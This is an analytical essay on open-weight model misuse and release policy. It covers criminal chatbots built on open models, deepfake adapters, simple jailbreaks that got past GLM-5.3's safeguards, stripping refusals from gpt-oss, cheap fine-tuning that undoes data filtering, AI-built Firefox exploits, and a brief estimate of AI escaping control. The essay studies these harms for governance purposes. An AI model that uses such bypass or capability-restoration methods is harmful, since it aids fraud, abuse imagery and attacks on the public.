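Both the base model and a date are known in only a few cases. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, whose seller had reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the military's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions built on an early Llama model. Reuters reported on it that November, and Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and that the Llama model was outdated.

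The security firm Cato Networks later traced another chatbot, offered under the WormGPT name since October 2024, to Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LameHug, malware that sent written requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands it returned. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

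*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined image models that people had fine-tuned to depict real individuals, nearly always women. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get round the limits on a much newer model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released nine days earlier.

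| Case | Base model and release date | Date of evidence | Age of base | Better open model, and how long it had been out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, for fraud | GPT-J, June 2021 | July 2023 | 25 months | LLaMA 7B (4 months) |
| ChatBIT, for military questions | Llama 13B, 2023 | June 2024 | up to 16 months | Mistral 7B (9 months) |
| A later WormGPT | Mixtral, December 2023 | October 2024 | 10 months | Gemma 2 27B (4 months) |
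| Deepfake image models | Stable Diffusion family, from August 2022 | December 2024 | up to 28 months | Flux.1 (4 months) |
| Deepfake image models | Flux.1, August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months | None clearly better |
| LameHug, for stealing files | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024 | July 2025 | 8 months | Qwen3-32B (2 months) |
| Forum talk about hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | June 2026 | 9 days | None clearly better |

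A base model's age can overstate how outdated it was when someone built on it. GPT-J was two years old when SlashNext wrote about WormGPT, but few open models that could run on modest hardware were clearly better until LLaMA's weights spread in March 2023. In all four text cases with a finished product, a better model of similar or smaller size had been available for only two to nine months.

### Cheap enough to run at home

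An abuser may use an old model because it runs on a computer they already own. Hardware is a real constraint, but it rarely favours old models, because developers keep releasing new small ones. ChatBIT's builders used a 13-billion-parameter model when Mistral 7B, about half the size, already did better on standard tests. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year, so a person with limited hardware can usually switch to a newer model.

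LameHug's operators did not need their own hardware to run Qwen2.5-Coder, because their malware accessed it through Hugging Face's hosted service. They could have used Qwen3-32B, which is the same size. They may have written and tested the malware before Qwen3-32B came out, or Qwen2.5-Coder may have been good enough for writing routine commands. The case is also weak evidence about the danger of published weights, because the host could have cut off access, as the developer of a closed model can.

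Surveys of exposed servers give some idea of what people run on their own machines. In January 2026 researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a popular program for using open models, and that strangers could reach over the internet. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common model families, although Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had been out since the spring of 2025. (Ollama's labels are coarse. It files Qwen2.5 and some small versions of DeepSeek R1 under Qwen2.)

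Most of these owners are presumably hobbyists and businesses. But an intruder who takes over one of their machines gets whatever model is installed, so criminals can end up using an old model because its lawful owner was slow to replace it. The intruder gains free computing power, but no capability they couldn't get by downloading a newer model.

People who make abusive images depend more on home hardware, because commercial image services block most of what they want. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and gets them removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that an ordinary laptop or desktop is enough to customise an image model. Even so, hardware did not keep them on the oldest and smallest base model. Makers of deepfakes immediately took up Flux.1, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, although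 it is roughly ten times the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Familiar tools and ready-made versions

Most people who misuse an image model don't customise it themselves. Hawkins and colleagues found that by December 2024, the sharing site Civitai held 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded these models, an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. One account had uploaded 975 of them. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts also counted 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, including some that imitated known victims of abuse.

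About 80% of the Celebrity models were adapters, small files that adjust a particular base model and generally don't work with a differently designed one. Someone who switches from Stable Diffusion to Flux therefore generally can't use the Stable Diffusion adapters they have collected. This is the best argument that familiar tools keep older base models in use.

However, people can rebuild the collection quickly. An adapter takes minutes to train, and uploads of Celebrity models jumped in the month that Flux came out. By December 2024, 44% of the Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. In a smaller sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, deepfake models based on Flux had 721,705 downloads on Civitai in under five months, nearly as many as the 759,049 downloads of those based on Stable Diffusion in over two years.

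This comparison probably exaggerates how far people had moved to Flux. The sample included only models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in their names, and uploaders had little reason to name the base when nearly everybody was using the same one. The sample's 1,884 deepfake models from Civitai were a small fraction of the 34,439 with the Celebrity tag, and many of those left out are probably based on Stable Diffusion. Flux became an important base for deepfakes within months, but the sample doesn't show that it had displaced Stable Diffusion.

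People quickly make harmful versions of text models too. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points to hundreds of "uncensored" versions of gpt-oss, from which people have removed the refusals. Someone who wants to cause harm therefore doesn't need to go back to an older model to find one that others have already modified this way. The number of versions doesn't show how many people use them for harm, and plenty of users simply dislike being refused.

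Buyers of criminal chatbots may be more attached to a product than to the model it runs on. WormGPT's first seller, in 2023, reportedly used GPT-J. A year or two later, other sellers used the name for chatbots that ran on Mixtral and on Grok, a closed model from xAI, so a buyer who remembered WormGPT could find a much better model under the same name.

### Weaker safeguards

Some developers have become much better at teaching models to refuse, but people planning harm don't need to go back to older models to avoid refusals. They can choose a newer model from a developer that hasn't improved as much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried simple ways of getting round the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while none worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded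 models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI had a similar experience. They spent over $100,000 using GLM-5.3 for hacking experiments against the Firefox browser, and the model never refused. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could just as easily do the same.

Abusers notice when a new model is permissive. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) includes a forum post from an offender who was surprised at how "uncensored" a model was and looked forward to its fine-tuned versions. The foundation removed the model's name, but it was probably a recent release, since the offender was still waiting for fine-tuned versions. Older models' weak refusals are therefore a poor reason to expect people to keep using them.

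### Skills that successors never learned

Stable Diffusion shows how filtering a new model's training data can keep an older model in use. Version 1.5 came out in October 2022 and version 2.0 the following month. Stability AI developed 2.0 and excluded pornography from its training images. In its October 2023 report, the Internet Watch Foundation quotes an offender who explained on a dark-web forum that the filtered data made it "much harder" to produce sexual images of any kind with 2.0 and later versions.

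Version 2.0 was newer and could make larger images, but it was worse for this purpose. Over two years later, the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face were 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model from July 2023. Hawkins and colleagues found that version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month. Abuse explains only part of version 1.5's popularity. Version 2.0 also put off many lawful users because it responded differently to familiar prompts and was worse at imitating named artists.

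It is unclear when a later open model overtook 1.5 for making abusive images. SDXL came out nine months after 1.5, and Flux 22 months after. If either was the first to overtake it, a developer who expected, from release dates alone, that 2.0 would make 1.5 irrelevant would have been wrong by at least eight months.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering text on topics related to biological weapons out of a language model's training data would keep the model ignorant of them even if someone later tried to teach it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only what the filter removed.

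To build the filter, they used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on these topics. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. In the weak version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

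They measured the result with multiple-choice questions about background knowledge related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because models can often guess an answer from the wording. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices together. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

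| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Averaged over the two biology tests, the strong filter removed about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. General ability hardly changed.

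O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of papers they had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the best of the added safeguards they tested.

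They also trained models on false information about the same topics. This did not improve on filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores on the biology tests, perhaps because even false biology made the models better at guessing.

The experiment is limited because its models were much weaker than leading open ones, and multiple-choice scores don't directly measure a model's ability to help with an attack. The filtered models could also answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. But the experiment isolates the effect of the training data better than the Stable Diffusion case does, because nothing else about the models changed.

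### How long a filter can protect a successor

The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning are less of an obstacle than they sound. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that anyone with suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

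Maiwald and colleagues tested the same kind of safeguard on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse on viruses but barely affected them on everything else. The effect was greater in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues then restored the lost performance by training on the missing sequences, which cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

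Restoring removed knowledge costs more in larger models, and new training methods could raise the price further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pushed a model away from an unwanted subject during training, instead of only leaving the subject out of its data. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to regain the knowledge as a model whose data had only been filtered. That is a big improvement, but a twentyfold increase would raise a $100 bill to only $2,000.

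Getting suitable text may be harder than getting computing time. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the papers and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to put together, and truly dangerous material would require experts willing to write or collect it. Getting the data is much easier for proteins, because the missing sequences are in public databases.

A newer model that never learned a harmful skill does not supersede an older model that did. The older model stays ahead at that skill until a developer releases an unfiltered competitor, or until someone teaches the skill to a filtered model and shares the result. Old unfiltered models may therefore matter for longer if developers filter new ones more thoroughly.

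Filtering would have to be nearly universal to have this effect, since one capable unfiltered release would end the old model's lead. Developers may be more willing to filter if the filters improve. *Deep Ignorance* discarded whole documents, many of them harmless, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing only the unwanted parts of a document.

How well filtering works also depends on the skill. Casper and colleagues conclude that it gives durable protection for whole fields of science, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. They note that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. Hacking is particularly hard to filter out because the same knowledge helps people write and defend software.

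Some developers are deliberately improving their models' hacking skills. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An old model is therefore much more likely to keep a unique advantage in biology or sexual imagery than in hacking.

### Attacks that reward the newest model

Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. An attacker who studies the fix can sometimes work out the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman, Barry and their co-workers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without human help.

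The team gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours per version. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, each time building a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed after the team had spent about $100,000.

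The task required persistence as well as knowledge. When one flaw was not enough to get past Firefox's protections, GLM-5.3 had to diagnose the failure, abandon failed approaches and combine several steps. On the most recent versions of Firefox, it also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. A model that fails at any of these steps is of little use to an attacker.

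Ament and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with older open models, so the result does not show how recently the ability appeared. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page provides a partial comparison. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. Anthropic's weaker public models, with their safeguards turned off, also built some, but fewer. These models are all closed and were released fairly close together. An open model from 2024 would probably do much worse.

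The usual reasons to use an old model are weak for this kind of attacker. The Epoch AI team spent most of its Firefox budget on preliminary testing and on building a realistic environment, and it could reuse much of that work with a better model. An attacker who had already paid for this work would save little by running a cheaper model that was more likely to fail. The attacker also has to work quickly, because Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week and the attacker loses the opportunity once users install them.

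New capabilities also attract people who make abusive images. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The foundation does not attribute them to particular models, and some may come from closed services. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still images, and old image models were already available before the rise in video, so they probably don't explain it.

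### Who gets noticed

The known cases are a biased sample. WormGPT's sellers had to advertise, ChatBIT's builders chose to publish, and LameHug contacted an outside service that investigators could identify. The Internet Watch Foundation searches the open and dark web but leaves encrypted chats and most paid-for content to the police.

Some of this bias makes the models look older than they were when people chose them. Suppose someone always starts with the newest open model, takes six months to build a product and attracts attention six months after that. Investigators will find a year-old model, even though the builder doesn't prefer old models. ChatBIT, the later WormGPT and LameHug could all fit this pattern.

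Other biases could also hide the use of old models. Private offline use leaves the fewest traces, and small, familiar models are well suited to it. Investigators also have trouble identifying a base model unless whoever built on it mentions it or makes a mistake, so careful people are probably missing from the table whichever models they prefer. The table's seven rows are too few to estimate what fraction of abusers use old models, but they are enough to show that not everyone moves to the best open model as soon as it appears.

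### Common harms and catastrophic ones

Fraud, harassment and abusive imagery do damage mainly through repetition. A fraudster needs a convincing email, and a model from 2023 can write one, so people may keep using old text models for fraud as long as the software runs. This adds little risk if newer small models do the job equally well. Old image models are a greater concern, because later developers may have filtered out the content an abuser wants.

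A catastrophic attack would need to succeed only once, and a group attempting it might plan very differently. A well-funded and patient group has less reason to settle for a familiar model and could compare the alternatives. It would choose an older model only if that model could do something the newer ones could not. None of the cases in the table involves such a group, so any judgement about one has to rest on experiments such as *Deep Ignorance*.

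If all the strong open models of 2027 lacked detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens but a model from 2025 had it, the older model would be the natural starting point for misuse, and later training methods could make it more dangerous than it was on release. But its advantage would be limited, because O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text that contained the answers. They also point out that if a search can find such a text, a person could read it without a model. The older model's advantage would matter most for knowledge that is hard to find in writing, such as the practical know-how of an experienced laboratory worker, and only if the model had learned it.

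## Can risk build up if every release is compared with the one before?

The case for a short horizon is that a developer can ignore most later improvements to its model, because other open models already match it or soon will. The main objection is that every developer can reason this way. Each release then looks harmless compared with the one before, while the total risk grows and nobody is accountable for it.

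### Ten releases under a 5% limit

Suppose a rule lets anyone publish an open model that is at most 5% more capable than the best one already available. The best model starts at 100 on some scale, and ten releases follow, each 3% better than the last:

100 × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 134

| Release | Capability | Gain over previous model | Gain over starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.0 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 3% | 6% |
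| 5 | 115.9 | 3% | 16% |
| 8 | 126.7 | 3% | 27% |
| 9 | 130.5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 134.4 | 3% | 34% |

The tenth model is 34% above the starting point, although every release stayed well within the limit. If a serious danger begins at 130, the ninth release passes that level, but the rule allows it just like the other nine. A limit of 5% above the starting point would have stopped the second release.

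The numbers are invented, but risk would build up even without compounding. Ten steps of 3 points each would still raise it from 100 to 130. At the recent pace of about one record-setting open model every seven weeks, ten such models would take around 16 months.

Each developer could also subtract the best rival model's score from its own model's score, as in the formula for a single release, and would find a lead of 3 or 4 points. Those ten leads add up to the full 34 points. Each calculation is correct, but this rule doesn't make anyone responsible for adding them up.

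*marginal risk is bs* also points out that a developer can easily get round a per-release limit by releasing smaller improvements more often. A company with a model 34% better than anything available would exceed the limit, but it could stay within it by publishing ten intermediate versions a week apart. A limit on the gain per year would prevent that, though the post's author had not seen anyone propose one.

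The post also warns that ten companies adding 1% each in a month would raise risk by 10%. For misuse, this is true only if each company's model goes 1% beyond the previous company's. If all ten publish models 1% above the same starting point, an attacker's best option improves by about 1%, unless the models are more useful in combination.

Accidents are different because their risk can add up even when nobody's capabilities advance. The post imagines a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory raises the monthly chance to 1.99%, nearly double, so the first is no excuse for the second. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about AI models that give bad medical advice, which do more harm as more people are exposed to it.

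Defences can improve too, so growing capability doesn't always mean growing risk. If each release makes attackers 3% more effective and defenders 2% more effective, attackers gain about 10% on defenders over ten releases ((1.03/1.02)¹⁰ ≈ 1.10), compared with 34% if defences don't improve. If defenders also improve by 3% each time, attackers gain nothing. The objection is therefore strongest where defences improve slowly, as in hospitals that take months to install a software patch.

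### Which baseline the warnings reject

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described the consensus in favour of assessing marginal risk, but said that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable and keep that threshold stable. Otherwise they could end up in a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small increases in risk accumulate until somebody releases an unacceptably dangerous system without realising it.

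Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning in the 2026 edition and list it among the key points of their section on open models. They no longer mention the frog there, or the need to set a stable threshold first. Leaving out the threshold matters because setting one was the advice to developers for dealing with the problem.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object to comparing each open release with the previous one, calling it a "slippery slope". Nobody can withdraw a mistaken open release, so it becomes part of the baseline for the next. They argue that risk could grow exponentially as more models come out every year.

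They don't reject marginal risk altogether. They want developers to look for substantial increases in risk over ordinary tools such as internet search, and to leave a larger safety margin for open models. If a company would set its limit at the level of a human expert, they suggest an open model should stay well below that, perhaps halfway.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) describes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by including only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. The paper found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. In the ten-release example, the last model is 34% above the fixed baseline and 3% above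 the moving one.

Some other industries have a moving baseline that makes things safer. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. When an AI developer compares itself with a less careful rival, each lapse lowers the standard instead. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

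A fixed baseline also has problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, calls the build-up "risk creep", but it also warns that a standard frozen in 2023 could hold back careful developers while others carry on. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A developer measuring against 2023 would eventually count many things that anyone can already do as new risk, and its result would not help decide whether one more release matters.

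### Would someone else release it anyway?

A developer using a moving baseline often has to predict other developers' releases. The prediction is most reliable when rivals work independently and have published their schedules. For example, Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July 2026. Another developer with an equally capable model ready in early July could reasonably have treated its release as making that capability available a few weeks earlier.

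Even then, the developer has to allow for delays. Suppose it could publish in January, and a rival has an 80% chance of publishing an equal model in March. If the rival fails to, the next equal model arrives in September. On average, the January release brings the capability forward by

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 months

If the rival's chance is only 50%, the average is 5 months. Companies do miss release dates, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.5, so the argument that someone else would release it usually justifies expecting a smaller effect, but seldom no effect.

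A developer cannot justify a release by pointing to another model that depends on it. Meta could not have excused publishing Llama 3.1 by pointing to Llama-Nemotron Ultra, because Nvidia made that model from Llama's weights. A rival may also launch a model earlier than planned to keep up, in which case the first release helped create the baseline that seems to justify it.

The effect of precedent is harder to trace, but several companies have written policies that take other developers' conduct into account, at least for safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Under a February 2025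 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September. When enough companies have such clauses, one careless release can change what the other companies' policies permit.

Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy v3* says the company expected its first safety policy to encourage others to introduce similar ones, in a "race to the top". If one company's caution can influence its competitors, weakening its commitments presumably can too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, warns that other companies may use Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also concludes that admitting to constraints is better than keeping promises nobody will follow. An Anthropic employee's personal post, also called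 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

These statements about what companies might do are weak evidence of how often one release causes another, but they do show that a developer shouldn't treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed.

Two developers may each publish because they expect the other to, even though each would hold back if it were sure the other would. Their choices then make both predictions correct. *marginal risk is bs* compares this to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters do best by cooperating but will chase hares alone if they doubt their partners. Developers in that position mainly need a credible way to reassure each other. If each would gain by publishing whatever the other did, reassurance wouldn't be enough, and somebody would have to enforce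 a limit.

### The models that followed gpt-oss

The case of gpt-oss shows how hard it is to tell these situations apart. OpenAI postponed its release in July 2025 for more safety testing. On 25 July, before gpt-oss came out, Alibaba published a version of Qwen3 that scored higher than gpt-oss on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI's delay therefore did little to hold back the general capability of open models.

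Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks after gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety evaluations. The sequence alone doesn't show whether gpt-oss affected their timing or their decisions about testing. A leading model takes months to develop, and both companies were publishing strong open models before gpt-oss appeared, so they could have released the same models on the same dates without it.

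The later models also support OpenAI's decision less than they seem to. OpenAI was concerned about what an attacker could achieve after fine-tuning, and its fine-tuned model beat the open models it was compared with on some biology tests. Without similar tests of the later models, nobody can tell from their general ability whether they closed that gap.

Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's comparison with existing models as a "moving target", made without outside oversight. OpenAI also checked the fine-tuned model against its "High" danger level, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* defines that level as a significant increase in "existing risk vectors for severe harm". Unless the definition includes a date, "existing" could mean whatever is available on the day of the test, and the danger level could rise over time too.

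### What restraint would achieve

A developer can accept the accumulation argument and still doubt that holding back would help. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Google DeepMind likewise regards some precautions as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry takes them. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a single company to stop the build-up, but it also supports a common limit, because the developer is objecting to its rivals' lack of one.

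Open releases also bring benefits that build up. Tse and colleagues list research that needs direct access to a model's weights, versions for languages that large companies neglect, and security tools that defenders can adapt and run themselves. Researchers with little money can build on each release instead of starting again. The value of these benefits is hard to measure. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 had an economic impact of €65 to €95 billion, and suggests that open AI models might have a similar effect. However, the estimate is for ordinary software.

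A developer should measure a model's benefits and risks against the same baseline, either the previous model or a world without any of these models. If a new model is only 3% better than one people can already download, they could have done most of what they will do with it using the old one. The developer can't count everything useful about the new model as a benefit while counting only the danger it adds.

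AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for permitting powerful open models by default. Regulators would restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that they couldn't reduce at lower cost, and only with evidence that met a minimum standard of confidence. This would guard against bans based on speculation. But if regulators judge each release separately, and each adds only a little risk, the evidence against any of them will rarely be strong enough. The standard would work better if regulators could apply it to a level of capability, whichever model reached it first.

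Developers can add such a limit without giving up marginal comparison. With a fixed limit of 130, the first eight releases in the example pass and the ninth doesn't. Below the limit, marginal comparison still shows which releases deserve the most testing. Tse and colleagues would compare a model with existing ones but suspend any release that crosses a "red line", and they want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

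### Greenblatt's argument about withholding

In 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, asked what would happen if open models in general reached that level, rather than what a single release would change.

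He estimated about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which no such model was open and closed ones had good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% increase would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a larger increase or deadlier outbreaks. He describes the estimate as very uncertain.

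Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths. He puts the chance that AI systems will escape human control and take over at roughly 30%. He expects open models to reduce that chance slightly, because safety researchers outside the big companies could retrain and examine them and the public would see what AI can do. But because the expected death toll is large and the benefit is uncertain, he would not campaign for such releases. He also advises people mainly worried about a takeover not to campaign against them.

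Greenblatt thinks withholding weights becomes clearly worthwhile once models are more capable, for example when they can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The case for open models would also weaken if safety researchers had better access to closed ones. He is unconvinced by opposing early releases just to set a precedent for later ones, since that would mean a hard political fight for a doubtful gain.

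Greenblatt's conclusion depends on a very small change in the risk of human extinction. If open models caused 500,000 deaths over five years, they would save as many lives in expectation by reducing the chance of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points (500,000 / 8.2 billion). Nobody can measure a change that small or be confident of its direction, and Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable. If open models instead raised the chance of extinction by the same amount, expected deaths would double to one million.

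His estimate avoids the accumulation problem because it covers all open models at that level together. The first such model might account for most of the deaths and the second for few. A regulator deciding whether to allow any of them should start from the full 100,000 deaths, but a developer publishing the second would need a separate estimate of what its model added.

### What this means for an old model's growth

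The accumulation argument doesn't show that developers need to worry about an old model's later improvement. In the ten-release example, risk builds up even though no model improves after release. If outsiders raised the first model from 103 to 113, the fifth release would still pass it, and the best open model at the end would still be at 134. The newest models raise the total, and improving an old model adds nothing to it once they have overtaken the improved versions.

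If releases are compared with the original baseline of 100 instead, the first model's rise to 113 counts as a 13% increase for as long as copies exist. This raises the risk recorded for the old model, but an attacker who already has a model at 134 gains nothing from the improvement.

A model's improvement after release can still add to the build-up if it raises the baseline for the next release. Suppose outsiders improve each model by 2% before the next one comes out, and each developer then aims for 3% above the best improved version. The tenth release comes out at about 161 instead of 134. This happens only if developers use the comparison to set their targets. If they would have released the same models on the same dates without it, improvements to the old models don't change the total.

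A fixed limit that binds every developer would make a model's growth after release matter much more. Suppose nobody may publish an open model above 130. The eighth release, at 126.7, is allowed, and outsiders later improve it by 5% to 133. No developer can then lawfully publish a stronger open model, so this one could remain the most dangerous available for years. A fixed limit is the usual remedy for accumulated risk, but it would remove the main reason for judging growth over a short horizon, at least for models close to the limit. Whoever sets the limit would have to apply it to the level a model could reach after several years of outside improvement, which means leaving room for that improvement below 130 at release.

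## What horizon do developers and rule-makers use, and what would a better one look like?

Developers and rule-makers increasingly accept that people will improve an open model after its release, but they rarely decide how many years of improvement to allow for. When their documents give a time period, it usually refers to something else, such as how long an attacker would work or how long a company must keep records.

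In 2024 a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended monitoring open models before deciding whether to act. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* treats leading closed models as an early sign of what open models will probably be able to do "within months or years". Organisations that sent NTIA comments estimated the current lag between closed and open models at anywhere from six months to a year and a half, though Meta thought no general estimate was possible. Stability AI pointed out that the lag had shrunk, since an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but Llama 2 took only about eight to rival GPT-3.5.

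### Baselines, later improvement and time limits

Company policies tend to compare what people could do with a model to what they could do without it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) defines thresholds by "the level of uplift a model provides towards realizing a threat scenario", but this definition doesn't specify which year's tools to use as the baseline. OpenAI made its comparison for gpt-oss on a single date. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the model "does not substantially advance the frontier" of open models in biology, meaning the frontier in August 2025.

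The EU's baseline for acceptable risk shifts less. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer must assess each risk against tiers it set in advance, so a rival's careless release does not automatically make the next one acceptable. The code does use comparison when deciding what developers must publish. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they need not publish summaries of their safety reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

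Developers' policies are often open to interpretation on whether tests should account for improvements made after a model's release. Zhang collected what twelve companies' policies said about attackers as of April 2026. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", where elicitation means getting as much as possible out of a model. Microsoft wants its testers to extrapolate to the resources attackers would have. Either standard could cover methods invented after release, but neither specifies how far ahead testers should look. The EU Code comes closer to doing so. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, it includes a safety margin for gaps in testing and for people getting round safeguards, and an assessment that considers forecasts about algorithms.

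The Code also moves some of the responsibility to whoever makes the improvement. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes the provider of the new version. That could work for a company like Nvidia, which put its name on its improved version of Llama, but not for an anonymous account that uploads a hacking model.

Very few of the policies specify how long an attacker would work. The coding company Magic imagines a malicious undergraduate "spending 3 months and $1m in compute". Meta refers to software flaws that human experts would need a month or more to find. Both figures describe the effort behind one attack, which could begin years after the model's release. In the passages Zhang found, Google DeepMind distinguishes "low to medium resourced actors" from well-resourced states but gives no time period for either.

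Other periods concern administration. Meta promises to review its policy "at least annually", and the EU Code requires developers to keep safety records for at least ten years. (Meta may already have replaced the April policy. Releasebot's *Meta AI Updates & Release Notes* reproduces notes for its Muse Wonder model that refer to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework".)

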